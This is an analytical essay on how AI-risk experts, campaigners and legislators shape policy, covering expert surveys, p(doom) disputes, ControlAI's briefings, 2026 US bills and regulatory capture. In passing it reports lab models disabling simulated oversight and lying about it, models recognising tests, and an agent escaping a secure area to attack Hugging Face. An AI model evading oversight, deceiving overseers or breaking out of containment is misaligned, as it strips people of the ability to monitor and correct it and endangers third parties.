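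The study supports a narrower claim than its headline. A panel of people who work on AI risk thinks very costly harm is quite likely within five years, but its members disagree on how likely the worst harm is. They also chose to take part, and people who answer long surveys about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do.

### Why experts disagree about extinction

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed mostly people outside the network. He emailed 1,090 people, mainly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who took part, most were academics. At most about ten were safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey.

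Of these experts, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two statements are compatible because agreeing with the first commits an expert to very little.

Each group's average answers are more informative. The scale runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

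| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The groups hardly differ on whether advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, but they differ much more on whether people could simply switch such a system off. If these small samples are representative, the disputed step in the argument for loss of control is the claim that human countermeasures would fail.

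Field finds that expert opinions cluster into two outlooks. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off, and that companies should build AGI fairly soon. Others see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species than software, and want developers to be much more cautious.

The experts who thought of AI as a tool also knew less about safety research. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as survival. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", or methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism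 comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

Field has only weak evidence for that explanation, which would support the teaching view because experts who lack information can be taught. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, so the worry may have come first. Field tested persuasion directly by giving respondents one of four short passages at random, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. None changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result gives no sign that the sceptics had simply never heard the arguments.

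Field's respondents answered before the AI advances and incidents of 2026, which may have changed more minds than the passages did. Forty-two per cent of them thought AGI was too distant to worry about, and that share would probably be smaller today.

### How the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 wanted a common scientific account of AI's risks, and the *International AI Safety Report* is the result. More than 30 people led by Yoshua Bengio wrote the second edition, which came out in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to senior scientific advisers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers considered all the comments but had the final say on the text.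 Britain's AI Security Institute helped run the process.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, was a senior adviser to the report, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor was one of its writers. Both are prominent critics of extinction forecasts, so the report reflects more than the network's own views. But at least six of its writers also co-wrote the Delphi study, so an official who reads both documents is hearing from some of the same people twice. Many of the Delphi study's co-authors also served on that study's expert panel.

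Bengio and colleagues think people would lose control of AI systems only if the systems had abilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans, and tended to use those abilities against people's wishes. Someone would also have to deploy the systems where they could do serious harm, for instance with access to cloud computing or an energy grid.

Bengio and colleagues judged from evidence published before December 2025 that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities but showed early signs of them. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. They had also become better at recognising when someone was testing them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

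The report does not settle how worried governments should be. Some experts consider human extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never have the abilities needed to cause it, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace this disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them, so more tests of present models can only partly resolve it.

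The International AI Safety Report says governments face an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report sets out the evidence but recommends no particular policy, because the choice between those two errors depends on values as well as science, and because governments with very different interests had asked for a report they could all use. Some contributors would probably also have left if it had made recommendations, since Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions that many in the network want.

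This restraint makes the report more credible, but it also limits the report's influence under Haas's theory, in which experts persuade officials by telling them what a given action would lead to. Bommasani (2025), one of the report's writers, makes a related criticism in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. He argues that several bodies produce evidence on AI policy and a few have begun to synthesise it, but none turns it into a consensus. He wants NeurIPS to run trials based on the experience of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and rejects the objection that AI researchers disagree too much for this to work.

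The speed of AI development also makes consensus difficult, whereas climate scientists had decades to build theirs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) issued an interim update to the report, explaining that AI was moving too quickly for one edition a year.

### Whether extinction probabilities can guide policy

Many people in the network express their beliefs as a "p(doom)", or probability of doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating one, and that "doom" can mean extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation. According to Field, the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts his at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun puts his at effectively zero.

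Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore such probabilities. They ask how a forecaster could justify one to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they understand the physics well enough to estimate how often one happens from thousands of smaller impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, so the forecaster has only their own judgement to rely on.

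Those judgements vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and forecasters with excellent records spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecaster at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero.

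A good track record would not show whom to believe. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only about one question in a hundred, and only slightly on that one. Their average scores under a standard logarithmic rule differ by roughly 0.0001, which is easily lost in random variation. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to tell which was better, assuming the two answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, a similar calculation gives something like a hundred thousand, which is still far more than anyone makes.

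They also suspect the estimates are too high, since people who already fear AI are more likely to join the network or take up forecasting. Officials may also misread the numbers. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent.

The main reply to doubts about experts' risk estimates is that governments cannot wait for better numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Like AI experts, those engineers had no large statistical trials. Officials often have to work with rough and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) adds that gathering evidence usually means building powerful AI, which increases the risk if it is real.

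Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. A reader who commented on their essay made the good point that it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate the risk.

The two sides agree more about policy than their dispute over risk estimates suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. Testing models before release fits that advice, because it is useful to know that a model can hack whether or not AI could ever kill everyone. Their advice does not extend to halting AI development. A government would need much stronger grounds to impose the burdens of a halt, and Narayanan and Kapoor seem right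 that no existing risk estimate can provide them.

They go further and put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, arguing that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a respectable political principle, but it is not evidence of how dangerous AI is, and someone who thinks the danger is irreversible could reasonably put the burden on the developers. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes their factual claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first giving it the right goals.

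### Which of Haas's four features the network has

The network's members share values, as Haas required, since they think governments should give high priority to preventing catastrophe. The main dispute about values is with researchers in neighbouring fields. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find no consensus on what AI safety covers, and object that many in the field treat bias and privacy as marginal.

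Experts in the network share only some causal beliefs. Most accept that a capable system could acquire goals nobody intended and resist correction, but they disagree about how likely this is and how soon it might happen. Most of the AI profession has not accepted the whole argument. The network can still count as an epistemic community, since Haas allowed for one within a divided profession, but officials cannot treat its account of loss of control as the view of AI researchers in general.

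The experts also share a policy enterprise in Haas's sense of a set of common practices. They test models and study ways to control them, and they want companies to disclose more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records agreement among researchers from many countries on what to study, and recommends that governments require leading developers to report more information. The agreement does not extend to stronger measures, such as a pause.

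The network most clearly lacks shared standards of validity. Its evaluators partly agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability, but its members disagree about what counts as evidence on loss of control. Some accept theoretical arguments and personal probabilities, while others want to see dangerous behaviour outside a laboratory. Even a clean test result is hard to interpret if the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Haas thought that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from a policy debate if new findings undermined their beliefs, but they could do so only if they had agreed beforehand which findings would count.

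The network therefore comes closest to Haas's definition when it warns about cyberattacks and weapons, risks that its members can test for in current models. Officials can reasonably treat its requests for testing and disclosure as the shared advice of many experts, but they have much less reason to treat any particular estimate of the probability of extinction that way.

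## What changes legislators' minds about AI risk

Experts can agree for years without legislators noticing. Members of Congress and Parliament deal with dozens of subjects, and few have staff who can read a technical paper, so someone has to bring AI risk to them and give them a reason to spend time on it. Campaigners disagree about how to do this. Some rely on evidence, some on stories, and others believe nothing will happen until an accident frightens people. Political scientists have tested the effects of evidence and stories on legislators, and events in the United States in 2026 showed what effect a scare can have.

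### Experiments on state legislators

In late 2021 Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices on behalf of an AI think tank to test whether a story about AI would get a legislator's attention as well as expert information would. Some offices received a story, such as the arrest of Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly identified with facial recognition software, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others received neutral facts with a fact sheet. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each of the three kinds of email had two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics, and the Schiffs assigned the six emails at random.

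They then recorded who clicked on the links, registered for a webinar on AI, or attended it that December. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, they report that, compared with the control emails, expert information raised this engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent. They treat expert information and stories as equally effective. The ethical version worked as well as the economic one among legislators of both parties.

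Both figures are relative increases. If 50 of every 1,000 control emails had got a response, the expert version would have got 64 and the story 67. The experiment also measured attention rather than persuasion. A staffer can click on a link about facial recognition without changing her mind or mentioning it to her boss. The stories the Schiffs describe were about a wrongful arrest and a trade rival, so we can't tell how a story about human extinction would have done. They sent their emails about a year before ChatGPT came out.

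Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of policy stories on state legislators and found that such stories can also undermine support, in this case for early childcare policies. Persuading a legislator probably takes different skills from getting her to open an email.

Most theories of lobbying assume that information changes the positions legislators take, but *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) pointed out that there was little direct evidence for this. To gather some, Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student, worked in 2015 as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs in a Southern state that he does not name. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and briefed each of about 75 legislators on four of them, chosen at random. Each legislator got a short written report and about 15 minutes of discussion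 covering all four bills. Zelizer then looked at which bills the legislators cosponsored, or publicly added their names to in support. In *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (Grossmann 2022), he said that he had to talk to about 20 legislators to gain one cosponsor.

Zelizer returned in 2016 to test whether the effect spread from briefed legislators to their colleagues through what political scientists call cue-taking. Legislators in that state shared offices, and their assistants talked all day in the same room. When he pooled the data from both years, he found that briefing one legislator also influenced the officemate, with an effect about 60 per cent as large as the effect on the briefed legislator.

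Christian Fong found cue-taking in the US Congress too, by looking at members who joined a committee in the middle of a session, when little else was changing. Colleagues who had often cosponsored a new committee member's bills began to vote with that member about four more times a session. That is a small increase, but they already agreed on 73 per cent of votes, which left little room for more. A group with few staff might therefore do better to convince a handful of legislators whom others already trust on technology than to try to persuade every member.

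Zelizer doubts that his results carry over to contested subjects. Veterans' bills are popular and obscure, and he expects much less cue-taking where legislators already have better information. His dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), reports that information influenced legislators most on bills they were ideologically inclined to support anyway. This result fits the teaching view and the realist view about equally well, since the briefings taught legislators something but mainly moved them towards positions they already favoured.

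Even a popular bill with new cosponsors can fail. One of the 16 bills Zelizer studied would have stopped a cap on state scholarships from penalising students who took extra classes for military training. Nobody had an obvious reason to oppose it, but it would have cost around half a million dollars, and it did not pass.

### Wording and staff

Experiments of this kind show little about how a policy changes once somebody is interested. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people with policy roles in AI or biotechnology between late 2019 and 2020. The interviewees included civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, as well as people from companies and civil society groups.

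Several interviewees thought wording matters a great deal. An official who asks a finance ministry to fund "preparedness" will face pointed questions about what that is and what return it brings, and budget officials have no standard definition of it. One interviewee said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" as a phrase closer to what officials already do. Another, who had left the civil service for a nonprofit, hoped that within a few years they could mention existential risk to a four-star general without looking like a "doomsday prepper".

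The interviewees also thought words matter most early on. One with experience at the United Nations said you can rarely make a difference once political positions have "crystallised". This is close to Cross's finding that experts do best when they influence the terms of the first debate.

The most concrete story came from an expert who works to influence legislators. He had persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to take certain catastrophic risks more seriously, and then helped the aide change a small piece of wording in a directive so that a significant amount of money would go to ethics research on the subject. If his account is accurate, he changed policy without changing the mind of the member, who, he said, "doesn't really actually care or understand these issues".

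Nathan and Hyams found their 16 interviewees through trusted contacts and do not claim that they represent all policymakers. People whose job is persuasion are also likely to remember the times it worked. But the story fits what Cross reports about technical stages of policymaking, and it helps explain why Open Philanthropy thought fellows in congressional offices were worth funding.

Some interviewees expected persuasion to achieve little before a disaster. In late 2019, months before the Covid-19 pandemic, a senior health expert compared pandemic preparation with American homeland security, which the government had rethought only after September 11. He feared that something would have to happen first, and that "after that, it's too late".

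### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), went against the advice to avoid alarming words. Its staff wrote a four-sentence statement for British parliamentarians to sign. The statement begins with the 2023 warning about extinction, says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. When the staff showed a draft to some MPs and aides, all of them said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

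Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, began the briefings in autumn 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that most of the first parliamentarians she met had used a chatbot for simple tasks and knew little else about AI. MPs typically had three to five staff, who spent much of their time on constituents' problems. Several parliamentarians said that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that they found it refreshing to hear about the risks.

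She soon learned not to open with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because parliamentarians would ask how and she did not have the standing to answer convincingly. Instead, she handed over the list of people who had signed the 2023 statement, explained who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were, and gave parliamentarians time to read the names. This matches Peter Haas's description of officials who cannot judge the evidence and so judge the people who vouch for it. Some parliamentarians suspected that company bosses were exaggerating the danger to attract investors. She replied that independent scientists had also warned of the danger, and that some employees had given up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

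By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed. Over the whole campaign the figure is about one in two. By May 5, 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatures, 93 from the House of Commons and the House of Lords in almost equal numbers, and 32 from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. These figures all come from the campaign. On the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author estimate that the signatories make up about 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians, but the five chambers have around 1,700 members, so the share would be closer to 7 per cent.

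ControlAI's one in two and Zelizer's one in 20 measure different things. Zelizer briefed legislators on bills he had picked at random and counted only the support that his briefings added. ControlAI had no control group and met only legislators who accepted its invitation, who were presumably more curious or more worried than their colleagues. Hardly anyone would have signed ControlAI's statement without the campaign, so it can fairly take credit for the signatures. It is harder to say how many signatories changed their minds and how many were already uneasy about AI.

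The statement also falls short of what the campaign wants. It does not mention a ban, and a Labour MP who signs it is asking a Labour government to do something it has promised. García Martínez reports that more and more parliamentarians speak in favour of a ban, but the 125 signatures are not evidence of that.

García Martínez's later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, says the first ten signatures were the hardest because nobody wanted to go first. The next 30 or 40 came steadily through further briefings. After that, she says, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and interest spread from one parliamentarian to the next. This sounds like cue-taking, and it suggests that legislators can take cues from each other even on a subject stranger than veterans' scholarships. However, the published totals don't show much acceleration. ControlAI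 had over 100 supporters in February 2026 and 125 in early May, roughly the same monthly rate as before. At the end of July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune still gave the number as "more than 125" (Ahmed 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). ControlAI's staff may have turned to other work by then.

García Martínez also credits factors outside the campaign's control. Sexualised deepfakes made some parliamentarians doubt that existing law was adequate, and the speed of AI development made the subject feel more immediate.

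### From signatures to law

The assessment by lgonza is the nearest thing to an outside evaluation of the campaign, but it isn't very independent. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They declare this conflict of interest, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft. They compare the campaign with eight others in Britain and conclude that it was among the fastest and most efficient they could find.

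Their own data allow a stricter comparison, based on how many MPs each campaign signed up per year. We use MPs because they decide most British legislation.

| Campaign | What it asked MPs to support | MPs signed | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | A bill on climate and nature | 192 | About 5.5 years | About 35 |
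| People's Pledge | A referendum on the European Union | 87 | About 12 months | About 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

On this measure ControlAI is no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the People's Pledge. It had only about three people on the work, though, and was raising a subject few MPs had heard of. The People's Pledge started with 61 per cent public support for a referendum and won over Boris Johnson within ten days. The Big Ask had a coalition of more than 100 organisations and asked MPs only to sign an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that commits them to little. ControlAI's achievement is impressive for such a small team, but it does not seem to have found a method of persuasion that other campaigns lack.

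The Big Ask also achieved its aim of a climate law. The government announced a bill 18 months after the campaign began, and the Climate Change Act passed in 2008. ControlAI's supporters have so far produced only debates and proposals. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates that dealt with superintelligence, one of them on an international moratorium. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and colleagues from other parties proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report on what might cause such an emergency. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

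Sobel later introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. According to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the bill would prohibit the development of AI that could seriously damage national security by overriding or evading human authorities. It would also restrict work on their precursors, create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison sentences, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. The firm notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

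In Britain ministers control most of what Parliament passes, and ControlAI has had very little contact with ministers. In official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza found 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and their allies, and roughly one with ControlAI. ControlAI also briefed the prime minister's office. Cross's condition that experts reach all the top decision-makers they need is hard to satisfy through backbenchers, however many sign. The AI Security Institute has much more direct access to top decision-makers, because its chief technology officer advises the prime minister.

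ControlAI has since used its British method in Canada and the United States. In Canada, one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and Andrea (2026), who leads the organisation, credits this work with a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Andrea testified, as did a colleague from ControlAI and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute. The hearings put the subject on the parliamentary record, but several of the witnesses came from the same part of the AI risk network. In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices with a little over one full-time post. This work has not changed the law in either country.

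### The summer's incidents and Jacob Coxon

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked Hugging Face. The agent had reportedly been out for a week before OpenAI noticed. American legislators now had a real attack to respond to, rather than a laboratory test or a philosophical argument, and members of both parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act within days. But there was no general alarm. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer who leads ControlAI's campaign in the House of Lords, told Fortune that she "could not believe how far down" she had to scroll to find the story.

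The alarm came on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" this decade. He had worked there for only four months and had given up his shares, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Some of his former colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported his claim. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and Samuel Marks added that it could happen in the next few years.

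Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage in making a language model. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that his post had more than 100 million views within days. Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, then called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted the kill switch bill he had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Moran asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

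Some legislators reacted against the warning. A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same Democrat planned to rely on cue-taking, and supported a special committee on AI partly because it could "do that work for me" and save the staff from learning the subject.

### The Senate talks

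The best hope for a law that autumn was a Senate bill that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the commerce committee, was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Two days after Coxon's post, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it as early as the following week. The News International credits the post with bringing three senators from opposite sides of the debate together on the bill. The post probably sped up the negotiations, but at least some of the work must have come before it, because senators could hardly have got that close to introducing a complicated bill in two days.

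The next day, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the negotiators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

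Two other legislators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, used the moment to ask congressional leaders for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They wrote that swarms of rogue agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, and that industry-led evaluations were not enough. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, observed that the parties now cooperate most often in response to crises. His examples were the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that Congress passed after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol.

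The people who controlled the timetable were not persuaded. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX". When Coxon's post started the panic, the House had a few working days left before a six-week recess for the midterm elections. By September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the elections.

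The talks were at a standstill by the end of the month. Cruz and Klobuchar said their committee would do nothing before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, between the election and when the new Congress arrives in January. In October a draft bill by Anthropic leaked, and the company promised to revise it after safety advocates objected (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

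By December 4, three serious bills on advanced AI were in circulation, and the Cruz and Klobuchar bill was not among them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They also write that none of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas the September Senate draft would have.

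| Bill | Main sponsors | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before the companies use or release them; developers are liable for some unintended harm |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | A developer needs a licence before it can release an advanced model; independent organisations do the checking |
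| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations do the checking; no binding federal safety standards |

Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is the one Republican among them. It is also the first bill to deal directly with AI that improves itself. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require people to oversee the work, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of the Act's provisions would take 18 months to come into force.

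### Whether evidence, story, insider or crisis did the work

The heads of the leading companies had signed a statement about extinction in 2023, and Coxon essentially claimed in his post that their employees believe it. He offered no new technical evidence, but an insider can support that claim better than anyone else. Like the parliamentarians García Martínez met, legislators had wondered whether talk of extinction was a form of advertising. Coxon gave up valuable shares to repeat the warning, so he was unlikely to be advertising, and his colleagues' agreement made it harder to treat him as a crank.

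Being an insider can't have been enough, though, because Congress did not panic when Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, or when Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024. The obvious difference in September 2026 was that AI agents had spent the summer breaking into other people's computers. Those incidents had not caused a panic either when they first became public, so it seems most likely that they made the warning believable and that Coxon made people pay attention to it. One episode cannot prove this. The coming election and the large gains in model capability since 2024 may also have contributed, and some posts spread for no reason anyone can identify.

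The incidents probably had more influence on what legislators proposed. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the hacking as grounds for government testing, and the attack on Hugging Face came before the kill switch bill. A committee can draft very little in response to a prediction that everyone may die within the decade, but an agent that escapes from a test area raises questions about who should have been watching it and who could have switched it off. Haas expected officials to look for interpretations after a crisis, and experts had already worked some out several years earlier. The licence in the MONITOR Act, for example, resembles the plan that Jeff Alstott of RAND took to congressional offices in 2023, when few members were ready for it.

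Critics who see a funded movement can reasonably answer that these ideas were available because donors had paid for them. But donors did not pay for the hacking incidents, which gave legislators a reason to act that they could check in news reports and company disclosures without trusting the network.

The realists are right that the legislators who were persuaded faced people with more power. In September the members who wanted a law could not get a vote on one, and the White House responded with a voluntary accord. The Super Intelligence Force that Trump set up has since given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The election may matter more than any briefing, because Democrats will control Congress from January and several of them have called AI a priority for 2027. Any bill they pass will still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to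 override his veto. He may be more open to some of these bills than his posts suggest, since Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would largely put into law what his administration already does when it holds back a model.

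## Whether AI companies capture the experts and the rules

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft law on AI safety. Anthropic's staff know far more about advanced models than nearly anyone in Congress, so legislators had good reason to want the company's advice. They also had good reason to be cautious about that advice, because the law would regulate Anthropic.

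Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators serve private interests at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory in 1971, thought capture was normal and wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". In his version, established companies welcome strict rules, such as licences, because new rivals can't meet them. Later scholars added cases where companies get weak rules or none. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture doesn't require corruption. In AI, the technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that these conditions make capture more likely.

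Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. A good law that companies lobbied for therefore isn't capture, and neither is a bad law that industry didn't influence.

AI companies could bring about such outcomes in three ways. They could shape the rules by lobbying or drafting bills. They could shape what experts study and say by funding, hiring or dismissing them. Or officials could come to depend on what companies choose to tell them, even if nobody lobbies. Company control over experts and information would especially weaken the teaching view, since Haas assumed that officials could turn to people whose authority came from knowledge.

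### Whaling, bank capital and derivatives

*Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling* (Peterson 1992), in Haas's special issue, examines how the whaling industry, cetologists (whale scientists) and environmentalists competed to influence the International Whaling Commission, where governments set limits on hunting. The cetologists shaped particular decisions only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Industry managers had more influence before then, and environmentalists had more afterwards. The commission adopted stricter procedures in 1974 and a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. Both depended heavily on US government efforts to make other countries comply.

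The scientists of the 1950s had little to bargain with. Peterson quotes the fisheries expert John Gulland, who recalled that almost nobody was doing quantitative studies of whale stocks in 1955. The whaling fleets reported their own catches. Norway proposed in 1955 that the commission appoint its own inspectors, but the plan got caught up in a dispute over national quotas and never took effect.

Peterson credits the scientists, even at their weakest, with preventing the most destructive options in the early decades and the most protectionist ones later. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) gives them less credit for the later period. It describes a "whaling club" that improved partly because of better scientific advice, until the environmental movement "hijacked" it and scientific advice lost much of its influence.

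According to Kapstein's *Between power and purpose* (1992), central bankers in the early 1980s agreed that a run on one international bank could cause a global catastrophe, but not on what to do about it. Governments eventually adopted a common standard for capital, the cushion a bank must keep against losses. Kapstein attributes this to the power and shared purpose of the United States and Britain, and he doesn't claim that the central bankers were an epistemic community. The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement were in a similar position, since they agreed about a catastrophe but had no common policy.

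Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. *Transnational policy communities and financial governance* (Tsingou, 2003) traces how the Group of Thirty, a private body, influenced the rules for derivatives that banks trade privately. Its members worked in both banking and government, and Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, chaired it. According to FX Markets' *Group Of Thirty Derivatives Report Urges Self-Regulation By Market*, the group advised stricter internal controls at banks but no new government regulations. The Bank of England had issued warnings earlier in the year of the group's report. Officials in Britain and elsewhere supported self-regulation, and according to *Governing the Worlds Biggest Market* (2021), these markets grew largely unchecked until the 2008 crisis.

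If AI follows these cases, companies will have the most influence while they control the data and outsiders cannot measure the danger. They will offer codes of practice before any law passes. A crisis will weaken them, though campaigners and politicians may gain more from it than scientists do. Binding standards will come when a powerful government wants them. The voluntary accord that Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 looks much like the Group of Thirty's advice.

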